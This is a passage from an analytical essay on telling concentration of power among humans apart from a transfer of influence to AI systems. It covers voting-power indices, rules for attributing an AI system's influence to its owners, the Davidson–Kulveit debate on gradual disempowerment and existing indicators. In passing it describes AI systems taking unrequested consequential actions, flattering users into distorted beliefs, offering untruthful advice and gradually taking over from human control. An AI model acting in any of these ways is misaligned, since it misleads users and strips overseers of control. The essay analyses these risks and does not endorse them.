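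Even when the rules are known, results for separate institutions are hard to combine. A committee of five with one AI member and a board of 25 with five AI members have the same proportion of AI systems. Under majority rule, 40% of the committee's minimal coalitions are all human, but only 1.5% of the board's are, because larger coalitions are more likely to include an AI system. The average proportion of humans in a minimal coalition is 80% in both, so it is a fairer basis for comparison. But it does not show that humans can outvote the AI systems in either body.

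Adding up Banzhaf indices does not work either. By an approximation that Napel gives, each voter in a referendum with a million participants has an absolute index of about 0.0008, so the million indices add up to about 800, whereas a dictator's index is 1. A national total would therefore come almost entirely from referendums and elections, however little they decided. Even within one body, members' indices do not add up to their joint power. In the Council of 1958, the indices of France, Germany and Belgium sum to 0.81, but if the three had agreed to always vote together, their bloc's index would have been 0.75.

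Normalised indices add up to the same total everywhere, but one would still have to decide how much a central bank counts compared with a town council. Counting coalitions therefore does not remove Dahl's problem of comparing different kinds of response.

Computation is less of an obstacle. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) notes that calculating Banzhaf indices exactly is one of a class of counting problems thought to have no fast general solution. But random samples of the possible divisions give good estimates, and there are shortcuts for large bodies in which many members have equal votes.

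### What RAND recommends

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations. Researchers should test whether AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or filter the options that people see. Current safety evaluations don't measure any of these. Organisations and governments should track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own. Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Organisations should also check whether they could restore human decision-making. By June 2026, Moon and Boudreaux were developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

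How much a minimum level of human participation protects people depends on what it requires. If every decisive coalition must include at least one human, the committee with two AI systems complies, but so does a human dictator. Requiring at least three humans in every decisive coalition would rule out the dictator, and would also prevent any AI system on a five-member committee from casting a deciding vote. Neither rule would stop an AI system from choosing the shortlist, unless decisive coalitions were counted starting from the full set of options.

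The fourth recommendation covers whether people can regain control, which coalition counts leave out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the level of human influence at a given time from the probability that people lose it permanently. Suppose two committees each have two humans and three AI systems, with the same coalitions and Banzhaf indices. An elected parliament can dismiss the members of the first committee, but only a majority of the second committee can change its membership. The humans on the second committee therefore need the consent of at least one AI system to regain control.

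## Whose influence is it when an AI system acts for someone?

In the committee examples, the AI members acted for nobody, but most AI systems have a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. Calculating H therefore requires an *attribution rule*, which assigns the influence exercised through an AI system either to its principal or to the system itself. The same changes in a society can count as a transfer of influence to AI under one rule and as a concentration of influence among people under another.

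### One society, two diagnoses

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people once had 1% of all influence each. Now they directly exercise only 40% of it, split equally among them, and AI systems exercise the other 60%. Ten of the people own the systems in equal shares.

If the owners get no credit for what their systems do, every person has 0.4% and H is 0.4. People are still equal, so this looks like pure transfer. If the owners get full credit, each has 0.4% directly and another 6% through AI systems. The ten then hold 64% between them, H is 1, and the Theil index among humans is

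T_hum = 0.64 ln 6.4 + 0.36 ln 0.4 = 1.188 − 0.330 = 0.858.

That looks like pure concentration, and a worse one than Case A, where T_hum was 0.63.

| Credit to the owners | None | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| **Top tenth's share of all influence** | 4% | 34% | 64% |
| **T_hum** | 0 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| **Median influence** | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| **Part of the median's fall due to transfer** | 100% | 39% | 0% |

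The median stays at 0.4% because the person in the middle of the ranking owns no AI systems. The top tenth's share also fails to show whether an elite has gained, because it falls from 10% to 4% under one rule and rises to 64% under the other.

A rule that credits all of an AI system's influence to its principal is probably wrong, and so is one that credits it all to the system. Someone who uses her AI assistant to dictate a complaint to the council has influenced the council herself, and it would be odd to credit the assistant. But in 2026 AI agents took consequential actions that no principal had asked for, so giving principals full credit can also be wrong. For cases in between, a principle based on Dahl's subtraction is that owners deserve credit to the extent that their systems' effects would change if the owners wanted something else. Nobody is likely to test every important system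 this way, so whoever publishes an indicator should report H and T_hum under both all-or-nothing rules.

For H, the two results are bounds, because crediting people with more influence can only raise H. T_hum can fall outside its two values, so it is worth calculating a few intermediate cases too. Suppose the ten owners have no direct influence and the other ninety people exercise the 40 units. T_hum is then 0.11 with no credit and 0.75 with full credit, but it drops to 0 if the owners get about 7% of full credit, because everyone then has the same influence.

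### Rights of use and rights of benefit

A similar problem arose in companies long before AI. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of large American companies had lost control of them. As the companies grew, their shares scattered among many small holders, and managers took over by default. *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004) reports their figures for the 200 largest companies outside finance in 1929. In 44% of them, no single owner had a fifth of the shares, which Berle and Means considered roughly the minimum for control. Those 88 companies held 58% of the group's assets.

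The sociologist James Coleman built on this work in *Loss of Power* (1973). Ownership of a resource combines *usage rights*, which give direct control over its use, and *benefit rights*, which give a claim to what it yields. People who invest in a company or join an association lose power because they hand over usage rights in return for the greater benefits they expect. Coleman proposed methods for calculating how much power the people in a society have lost this way, and discussed how they try to regain it.

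Such a calculation cannot rely on income. Suppose each of 100 savers keeps control of 0.4 units of influence and puts 0.6 into a company that all of them own equally. If ten of the savers manage the company and ignore the rest, those ten control 64% of all influence and T_hum is 0.86. If an AI system runs the company and no shareholder can redirect it, H is 0.4. If the shareholders can in practice direct whoever runs it, they keep all their influence as a group. Everyone could receive the same dividends in all three cases, so records of ownership and income would not distinguish them.

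Control also comes in different kinds. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) lists three measures that Coleman proposed in 1971 for voting bodies: the power of the whole body to act, a member's power to prevent action, and a member's power to initiate it. In a committee of three that requires unanimity, each member can block any proposal that would otherwise pass, so the power to prevent action is 1. A proposal can fail in seven ways, and a given member could reverse the result in only one of them by switching from no to yes, so the power to initiate action is 1/7. Someone who can switch an AI system off but cannot steer it is in a similar position, and attributing everything the system does to that person would overstate their control.

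Later research casts doubt on how far managers escaped owners' control. From the 1960s, economists compared owner-controlled companies with manager-controlled ones, and Mizruchi reports that the differences in profit were small or negligible. Among the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1965, the best predictor of a chief executive's dismissal was a fall in profits the year before, and whether owners or managers controlled the company made no significant difference.

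This could mean that managers served owners faithfully, in which case owners deserve most of the credit for what their companies did. But standard economic theory offers another explanation, that the market forces every company to respond in the same way, whoever controls it. Owners would then receive profits without much choice about how the company made them. Profits would be just as ambiguous for companies that AI systems run. It would be more informative to see how a company responds when its owner asks for something unprofitable.

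Even people who accepted that control had passed from owners to managers disagreed about what it meant. Berle and Means feared a small group of managers who answered to neither shareholders nor the public. After the Second World War, sociologists such as Daniel Bell and Ralf Dahrendorf took the same change as a sign that the old ruling class had broken up and that society had become more democratic. Whether power has become more concentrated therefore depends on how many people gained control and whom they answer to, not just on whether owners lost it.

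Until recently, at least, only humans could gain influence by acting for someone else. Coleman (1981), in *Authority*, observed that a corporate body is intangible and so must act through people. These agents typically work for a wage and have no direct interest in the result, so their interests can conflict with their employer's. Like officials, they can also refuse to obey. If AI systems that never refuse replaced them, the owners might gain the influence that the employees lost, or the company might end up with no person directing it.

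In *Foundations of Social Theory*, Coleman returned to how power drifts towards those who hold usage rights, and to how people can withdraw those rights through "voice" and "exit". A shareholder uses voice by voting against the directors, and exit by selling the shares. But exit is of little use if AI systems that nobody can redirect run every other company too.

### Do owners keep control of their property?

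The most detailed debate about who would keep control began with *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson's response to the gradual disempowerment thesis. He thinks that, unless AI systems are misaligned, the likely result is concentration of power among humans. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes the notes as rough, and the number is not based on a calculation. Jan Kulveit, one of the thesis's originators, and several others replied, and Davidson answered many of them.

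Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but says a small fraction of them would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. If they do earn wages, competition might push those wages down to little more than the cost of the computers they run on, since companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. He also doesn't see why competition would require AI systems to own capital, since an owner could compete by letting AI systems make money without any oversight.

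An owner who doesn't oversee her AI systems keeps the right to benefit from them but has given up much of their day-to-day use. Whether she still has influence depends on whether she could redirect the systems and whether her company would survive if she did.

Kulveit's first reply is that property and taxation depend on the state, so the state would matter more once people lived on investments or redistribution. Davidson asks why it would matter more than now, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, says that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This answer shows that owners without other means of support would be more vulnerable, but whoever took their property could still be human.

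Kulveit also doubts that owners could keep up with a rapidly changing economy, and cites the essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, a landed aristocracy owned most capital and controlled politics in nearly every society. The new industries needed enormous investments, so aristocrats seemed ideally placed to dominate them. But within one or two centuries they had become minor players or irrelevant, in many countries without violence.

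The essay explains this partly by a change in what counted as capital. Factories and railways offered much higher returns than farmland, and many industrialists started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. Aristocrats could not buy a stake in every business, because most growth came from new companies. Even today, index funds mainly track established companies, and an ordinary investor who invests in start-ups through a pension fund has no real control over them. Investors also cannot predict where value will appear, so some of it always goes to others.

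One commenter objects that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, but others reply that this counts only the families who kept their titles and estates. A more serious problem is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people, so the history shows that owning most of the old capital doesn't guarantee owning most of the new, but not that humans can lose ownership of capital altogether. Another commenter argues that with strongly aligned AI, owners would be like aristocrats who had a proportionate share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Aristocrats in that position would probably have kept their share of wealth.

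Davidson answers the point about index funds in a similar way, arguing that people would not have to buy the whole market because their AI systems could choose investments for them, as venture capitalists do now. The participant answering for Kulveit points out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies at the time, however good their advice was. But a third participant notes that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and Davidson concludes that the rules favour the people who are allowed to invest. This seems right, because excluding most people from the best investments would concentrate wealth without giving AI systems a larger share.

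### Who decides what owners want?

Even if humans keep their money, AI systems might influence how they want to use it. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson concedes that AI may come to produce most culture, but argues that people would still be its paying audience. He expects people whom AI exploits to do visibly badly and lose status, and he expects others to copy those who choose culture that helps them flourish. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

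Kulveit replies that economists tend to take people's preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture can decide what audiences want. For example, he says, anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, and thereby the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich as the people running them. Davidson objects that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. The participant answering for Kulveit says these owners might be shareholders in companies competing to make the most effective clickbait, and so would not have chosen the content.

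One commenter doubts that producing more culture would be decisive. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his politics because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty, but AI could make wit abundant. If groups that favour human control funded only 1% of AI-generated content, that content might still be about as engaging as the other 99%, and people could choose the message they preferred.

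If Kulveit is right about culture, it is harder to tell whose influence is at work, even when AI systems obey perfectly. Suppose an owner tells her AI systems to lobby against a law because of what AI-generated news has led her to believe. The lobbying would not have happened if she had wanted something else, so by Dahl's subtraction she has influence. It also would not have happened if the news had been different, so whatever produced the news has influence too. These two effects overlap, and adding them would count the same outcome twice. Giving the owner all the credit hides this because it ignores where her wishes came from.

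### Do officials keep more than a title?

Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top of governments and AI companies could lose power. A few dozen people control the leading states and companies, and if alignment is solved, they could ask truthful AI advisers whether their present course would end in their own disempowerment. Because they are few and meet repeatedly, they should be able to agree not to compete so hard that they all lose control. He thinks ordinary citizens could well lose power once the state no longer needs their labour, but that would be concentration of power among humans rather than a transfer of influence to AI systems.

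Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge is often more a servant of the institution than its principal. His example is Britain's tax authority, which still works in the monarch's name. When its forerunners began collecting customs, around the 13th century, the monarch had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money.

Other commenters dispute the history. One points out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. The AI equivalent, on this view, would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. Another commenter says that medieval kings never had all the power they claimed, because they depended on nobles who could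 remove them. Both points are fair, but neither affects the narrower lesson that a title is poor evidence of power, and the second suggests that this was already true in medieval times.

Kulveit then asks whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state in general, officials might approve whatever the systems propose, leaving no human with real power. If they serve a particular person, such as the US president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, which the state and its citizens would fight.

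In the example of 100 people, suppose that the 60 units belong to government-owned AI systems. If the president gets credit for all 60, they have 60.4% of all influence and T_hum is 2.11. If the citizens share the credit equally, on the grounds that the state belongs to them, everybody has 1% and nothing seems to have changed. If no human gets any credit, H is 0.4. "Full attribution to the principal" is therefore incomplete when the principal is an organisation, because an indicator also has to specify which people get credit for the organisation's influence.

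Davidson asks what would make the systems loyal to the state rather than to its officials, and why those officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. He also asks why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. This last question is a strong objection to the idea that people would do badly under such a system, but a weaker one to the idea that they would lose influence, because a state could protect its citizens well without letting any of them decide anything.

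### What counts as misalignment

Much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to describe a system that does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He thinks people could still lose power to such systems without a few humans ending up in charge. If "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he accepts that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment. Davidson disagrees about the weaker standard. If AI met it, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he does about power-seeking AI.

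A co-author of the original thesis describes how even powerful people could lose control without misalignment. Someone might accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI system takes over his domain. Others would feel pressure to do the same, because anyone who refused might fall too far behind to matter later. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson replies that the story seems to involve misalignment, since otherwise the person could hand over to an AI system that represented his interests. The co-author denies this and says people may have to choose between short-term and long-term goals.

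The co-author's deeper worry is that safe systems may perform much worse than unsafe ones. Competition could then stop people from using a solution to alignment even after someone had found it. Davidson's estimate applies only where alignment is solved, and it is unclear whether that includes a world in which people know how to build aligned AI but mostly use something else.

### Davidson's case against himself

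Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In his first version, AI systems do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned. About twenty leading AI companies compete, along with several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular markets. People who hand more over to AI get ahead of their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing it over. They might decide that an AI system's wish to make paperclips is as good a use of resources as any, or that what happens in twenty years does not matter. They also prefer AI advisers that play down what humanity is losing. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use systems that provide a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99% towards what the systems want.

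The people in charge fail to stop this partly because there are hundreds of them, with different interests and beliefs. They do not expect to die, so they have less reason to act than they would in an ordinary catastrophe. Countries also cannot check each other's promises. One country's AI could confirm that another's will keep an agreement only by inspecting the other system's training data and code, and the other country refuses because nobody has verified the inspecting AI either.

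Ownership records would be very misleading in this world. If the ten owners in the earlier example deserved credit for only 1% of what their systems did, H would be 0.406, but it would still be measured as 1 if the owners were given full credit. Davidson considers the story coherent, though he doubts that culture would change so drastically and expects power to be concentrated enough to make coordination easier.

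In his second version, alignment is solved and companies know how to make AI truthful, but customers prefer to hear that they are right, and governments want systems that justify their competitive behaviour. Companies stop offering AI that is truthful about awkward subjects and convince themselves that their products are trustworthy, so even executives no longer get honest warnings. A minority still wants the truth, but it controls less than 1% of the world's wealth and would lose if people settled the most important questions by vote.

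Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but he still does not think the risk is large. AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want truthful models, and companies could use them internally even if they sold different ones. It also seems unlikely that every leading company would deceive itself for long, because any company that did not would have better information than its rivals.

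### Reading the two bounds

Choosing an attribution rule cannot settle the dispute, but the two bounds provide different information. H with no credit to principals falls whenever people route more of their influence through AI. If everyone in a society let a perfectly loyal assistant handle half of their affairs, this H would fall to 0.5 although nobody had lost any influence. This bound is best read as a measure of how much influence would be at risk if the systems stopped following instructions. H with full credit falls only when AI systems gain influence that nobody can assign to any human, so its fall is much stronger evidence of transfer.

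The gap between the bounds is the share of influence that AI systems with human principals exercise. When that share is small, the rule has little effect on the result. If AI systems exercised 5 of the 100 units, H would lie between 0.95 and 1, and the top tenth's share between 9.5% and 14.5%. With 60 units, the range is wide enough to include both diagnoses. The indicator therefore becomes less conclusive as AI systems make more of society's decisions, unless people also test whether principals can still change what their systems do.

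The choice of rule also affects how well a remedy appears to work. Davidson suggests that a state could tax AI, give everyone money to invest, and allow them to spend only the interest each year. Suppose such a policy divided ownership of the 60 units equally among all 100 people. With full credit, median influence would rise from 0.4% to 1% and T_hum would fall from 0.86 to 0, but with no credit, neither would change. The policy would spread the benefit rights, but people would regain influence only if their shares also gave them a real say in what the systems did.

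## What can existing indicators tell us?

Nobody publishes estimates of H, or of how unequally people divide the influence they hold, so anyone tracking where influence is going has to use figures collected for other purposes. One way to judge such a figure is to compare how it would change under pure concentration, as in Case A or the story of Apex AI, with how it would change under pure transfer, as in Case B or the story of the insurance company.

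| Indicator | Under pure concentration | Under pure transfer | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human share of influence (H)** | No change | Falls | None |
| **Inequality of influence among people** | Rises | No change | None |
| **Top tenth's share of wealth** | Rises if wealth follows influence | No change, or rises if owners keep the profits | 59% in the United States |
| **Equality of access to political power** | Falls if some social groups lose more than others | Little or no change | Yearly country scores up to 2025 |
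| **Labour's share of income** | Usually falls | Usually falls | 52.8% in US business |
| **Power gaps between AI companies and other groups** | Widen if AI companies gain | Widen, as if AI companies had gained | None yet |
| **AI's part in work, content and decisions** | Rises if the elite acts through AI | Rises | 79% of large firms used AI in 2025 |
| **Distorted beliefs and choices in chatbot conversations** | Could go either way | Could go either way | 0.076% with severe potential to distort beliefs |
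| **Overseers' ability to catch planted errors** | No change if the elite still checks | Falls | No regular series |

The indicators in the top two rows would be enough to tell the processes apart. Most of the others are informative only under certain conditions, because they measure wealth, income or AI use, and influence does not always follow these.

### Inequality among people

In the United States, the richest 10% of households hold 59% of wealth and the richest 0.1% hold 15%, while the poorer half hold less than 3%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). If a few people gained power by buying up companies and newspapers, the share of wealth held by the richest households would probably rise. But a president who takes control of the courts and the army may gain enormous influence without becoming richer.

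Wealth figures are even less suited to detecting a transfer. AI systems legally own nothing, so statisticians divide all household wealth among people, and the shares add up to 100% no matter how little control the owners have. The wealthiest people's share could even rise during a pure transfer, if they still received growing profits from companies they could no longer redirect.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, measures political power more directly. Its equal access to power index gives each country a yearly score from 0 to 1, which estimates how equal access to power is across socioeconomic positions, social groups and genders, according to Our World in Data's *Equal access to power index* (2026). Ideally, all groups could in practice take part in politics, hold office, put issues on the agenda and influence policy. V-Dem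 relies heavily on expert judgement. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) states that more than 4,200 scholars and other experts have contributed to its data on 202 countries and territories.

The index would fall if a rich elite took influence from everyone else. It might miss an elite that drew its members from every group, because it compares groups, not individuals. If AI systems took the same proportion of influence from every group, access would remain equal. On a strict reading, the score should then not change, just as the Gini coefficient stayed at 0 in Case B. Some experts might lower their scores anyway because nobody could influence policy any more, but then a transfer to AI systems would look like growing inequality among people.

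Expert ratings can show concentration of power quickly. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for the United States fell by 24% within a year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179. V-Dem describes Donald Trump's second term as a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency. However, if a future president signed whatever an AI system proposed, experts would probably still record a powerful presidency. V-Dem could reduce this problem by asking experts how often officials depart from AI recommendations.

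### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income has some of the best data, but it is among the least useful figures for telling the two processes apart. Wages shrink as a fraction of output both when Apex replaces workers with obedient machines and when insurers replace actuaries with systems that nobody can redirect.

Workers in US businesses outside farming received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Their share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) in FRED, a public database of economic statistics.

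AI cannot explain the whole decline in labor's share of US national income. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The decline therefore began about two decades before generative AI came into wide use.

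According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), statisticians calculate the labor share by adding up wages, benefits and employers' contributions and dividing the total by the value of output. They cannot observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so they assume that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. They leave out general government, non-profit institutions and households, so the figure covers about three quarters of the economy and excludes most of the officials whose decisions AI might take over.

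A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all US income. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Neither measure identifies who gained influence. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, businesses' labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.4%, while their other payments per unit, which include profits, interest and rent, rose by 8.6%. The statistics don't show whether the people who received this money could change what the businesses did. Concentration can also leave the labour share unchanged. A chief executive's salary counts as labour income, so an elite could gain at the expense of other workers within that share.

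### An index of power over AI

In 2025, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed a measure of how AI changes the balance of power. Following Dahl, they treat power as a relation between two actors. They describe A's power over B by six components:

- *bases*, the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or computing power
- *means*, the ways A can use them, such as passing a law or funding research
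- *scope*, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect
- *degree*, how much A can change the probability of each action, which is Dahl's subtraction
- the cost to A of influencing B
- the cost to B of complying.

The index would compare at least four groups: academia, civil society (which includes the public at large), the technology sector and government. Four groups have twelve relations between them, since A's power over B differs from B's power over A. Each relation has six components, so a full description has at least 72 entries. Separating large technology companies from start-ups would add more.

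Kim and colleagues say one could in theory combine a company's power over all the others into an overall profile. But they warn that the components may not be comparable, because one actor may have more resources while another has better means of using them. They therefore want to publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each pair and a detailed written report. They also do not want the index to reach zero, since governments should arguably have more power over regulation than technology companies.

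The proposal contains no values. It covers the first of ten steps that the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend for building an index. Kim and colleagues suggest that experts then choose the actors, indicators and data sources using the Delphi method. The experts would answer anonymously over several rounds, seeing a summary of everyone's answers after each round, until the answers settle. Anonymity is particularly important here because people from civil society might otherwise defer to those from technology companies.

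Such an index would show concentration if the technology sector gained power over the other groups, which Kim and colleagues believe is already happening. It could miss concentration inside a group. For example, if ten executives took power from everyone else in the technology sector, the sector's power over government might not change.

The index would probably misclassify a pure transfer of influence to AI systems as concentration of power in the technology sector, because it defines power as a relation "among human actors" and lists highly capable AI models among that sector's resources. If AI systems gained influence that no company could direct, the index would still count all of it as the companies' power.

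*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a framework for governing AI, treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people. Each can hold five kinds of power: economic, physical, authority based on consent, control of knowledge, and the ability to shape opinion. AI's power is most obvious in the last two. This framework could show a transfer of influence to AI, but not a concentration of power among ordinary citizens, because it groups them all as one actor.

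An index could combine the two lists of actors, but it would not yield shares of influence, because the power two actors hold over each other has no fixed total. For example, a regulator that wins the right to ban products gains power over a company, and the company may gain power over the regulator in the same year by supplying its software.

### How much of the work AI does

The researchers who introduced the gradual disempowerment thesis proposed measuring AI's role in three domains:

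- In the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
- In culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people create and how much AI creates, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are.
- In politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

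Most existing indicators would move the same way whether power became concentrated in a few people or influence passed to AI systems, because AI systems do most of the labor in both cases. Elections, for example, would lose their effect on outcomes either way.

Measuring AI's share of GDP would also require a rule for deciding when income belongs to AI, because when a hospital pays for an AI diagnosis, the money goes to the company that runs the system. The amount AI systems spend without anyone checking is a closer measure of whether influence has passed from humans to AI, although an owner may still be able to redirect a system she never checks.

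Current data mostly measure how many people and firms use AI. The share of large firms using it rose from 33% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to a summary of one of Barr's speeches in Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026). A firm that uses AI to edit emails counts the same in this figure as one that lets AI set its prices.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, aims to monitor gradual disempowerment by gathering metrics and news about AI's growing role in the economy, culture and other social systems. Such figures can show where to look for a transfer of influence to AI, but we would still need to find out who, if anyone, directs the systems.

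### What happens in conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of disempowerment in everyday AI use, analysed 1.5 million individual conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. In the paper, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own or their actions do not fit their values.

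A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion about government surveillance, call a user's partner "toxic", or write romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations in which people had found something moderate or severe.

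Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

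Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and regretting actions that Claude had guided in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since many people would not return to the conversation to report what happened. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, but it could be a change in who gives feedback.

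None of these rates can be converted into H, so the 0.076% does not show that people keep 99.9% of all influence. The study rates how well a conversation serves the user, while H concerns who determines collective outcomes. If the insurance company's customers understood their situation perfectly and acted on their own values, they would not be situationally disempowered, even with no way of changing their premiums. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural because it narrows the range of actions people can take.

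The rates also give every conversation equal weight. A minister who lets Claude decide her position on a tax, which could affect millions of people, counts the same as someone who lets it write a break-up message. The study covers only consumer chats, so it leaves out systems that set prices or screen job applications.

Even when a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, it is often unclear who gained influence. The most common mechanism of distortion was flattery, in which Claude agreed with what the user already thought. A company that trained its model to favour a political party would gain influence, but if a model repeats each user's suspicions back to them, millions of people could lose touch with reality without anyone gaining much.

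Effects on individuals could still contribute to a transfer of influence to AI systems. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone, while producing work that reflects their human members' values less well. Testing this would require comparing what the teams produce with what their human members want, and chat transcripts alone are not enough to make that comparison.

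### Using AI is not the same as losing power

An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed metrics do not separate uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. If everyone lets AI write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important. A programmer who used to spend a year on an application may now finish it in a week and still decide what it does. An index that counted AI-written code as lost influence would count this as a loss, even though she can now do more.

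This objection seems correct, and it applies to nearly every measure of AI's role in work, content and decisions. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with evidence such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular field. It also proposes three more specific signs of disempowerment.

One indicator is a decline in people's ability to predict what a system will do, but this is only loosely connected to their influence. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has power over the result, whereas someone who prompts an image generator and picks from what comes back is more like a curator. Yet the subjects of a dictator may know exactly what he will do and have no way to stop him. Unpredictability also doesn't distinguish concentration of power among humans from transfer of influence to AI, since human rulers can be as erratic as machines.

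Another indicator is whether people report feeling disempowered. Surveys are cheap and could cover a whole population, but people may not notice what they have lost. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A survey could also ask people whether they think companies, politicians or AI systems now make the decisions that affect them, but the answers would be better evidence of public opinion than of who actually decides.

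The most useful sign that influence has passed to an AI system is that the people who are supposed to check its decisions simply approve them. An organisation can test for this by sending overseers cases they ought to reject. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 AI recommendations, 50 of which contain planted errors. If she rejects 40 of those 50 and few of the others, her review makes a difference. If she rejects 2 of the 50 and 38 of the other 950, she rejects 4% of each group, which is no better than choosing at random.

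This comes close to Dahl's subtraction, because it tests whether the outcome changes when the case should lead a person to decide differently. It can also produce a number for organisations to publish every year. But as a commenter on the post points out, such tests tend to cover the failures people expect. Oversight can also fail after an official spots an error, if her employer responds slowly or fears liability for admitting the problem.

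A test of overseers also fails to detect concentration of power. Apex's executives could employ reviewers who catch every error but whose only standard is what the executives want. One would need to know who sets the standard as well as whether anyone enforces it.

### What is missing

The largest gap in existing indicators is the lack of a common unit of influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems decide the content of 60% of news articles and make 5% of major corporate decisions, but have no influence on legislation. If the three domains count equally, the AI share of influence is about 22%. If news counts for half and the others for a quarter each, it is 31%. If legislation counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, it is 6.5%. More data on the three domains would not settle which figure is right, because the figures differ only in the weight given to each domain.

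No direct estimate of H exists either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but offers it only as conceptual shorthand. The value depends on which forms of influence the assessor considers important, and it does not show how that influence is distributed among people. Heitzig and Potham provide a formula for people's ability to attain their goals, but they did not investigate people's ability to influence the power of others, which is essential to measuring concentration.

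Even without AI, there is no agreed estimate of how influence is distributed. Kim and colleagues cite the political scientist David Baldwin on common mistakes in measuring power, which include equating it with resources and reducing it to one number. Reading top wealth shares as shares of influence makes both mistakes. Counting who belongs to decisive coalitions avoids the first mistake, but works best where formal rules determine who decides.

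### A partial indicator for legislation

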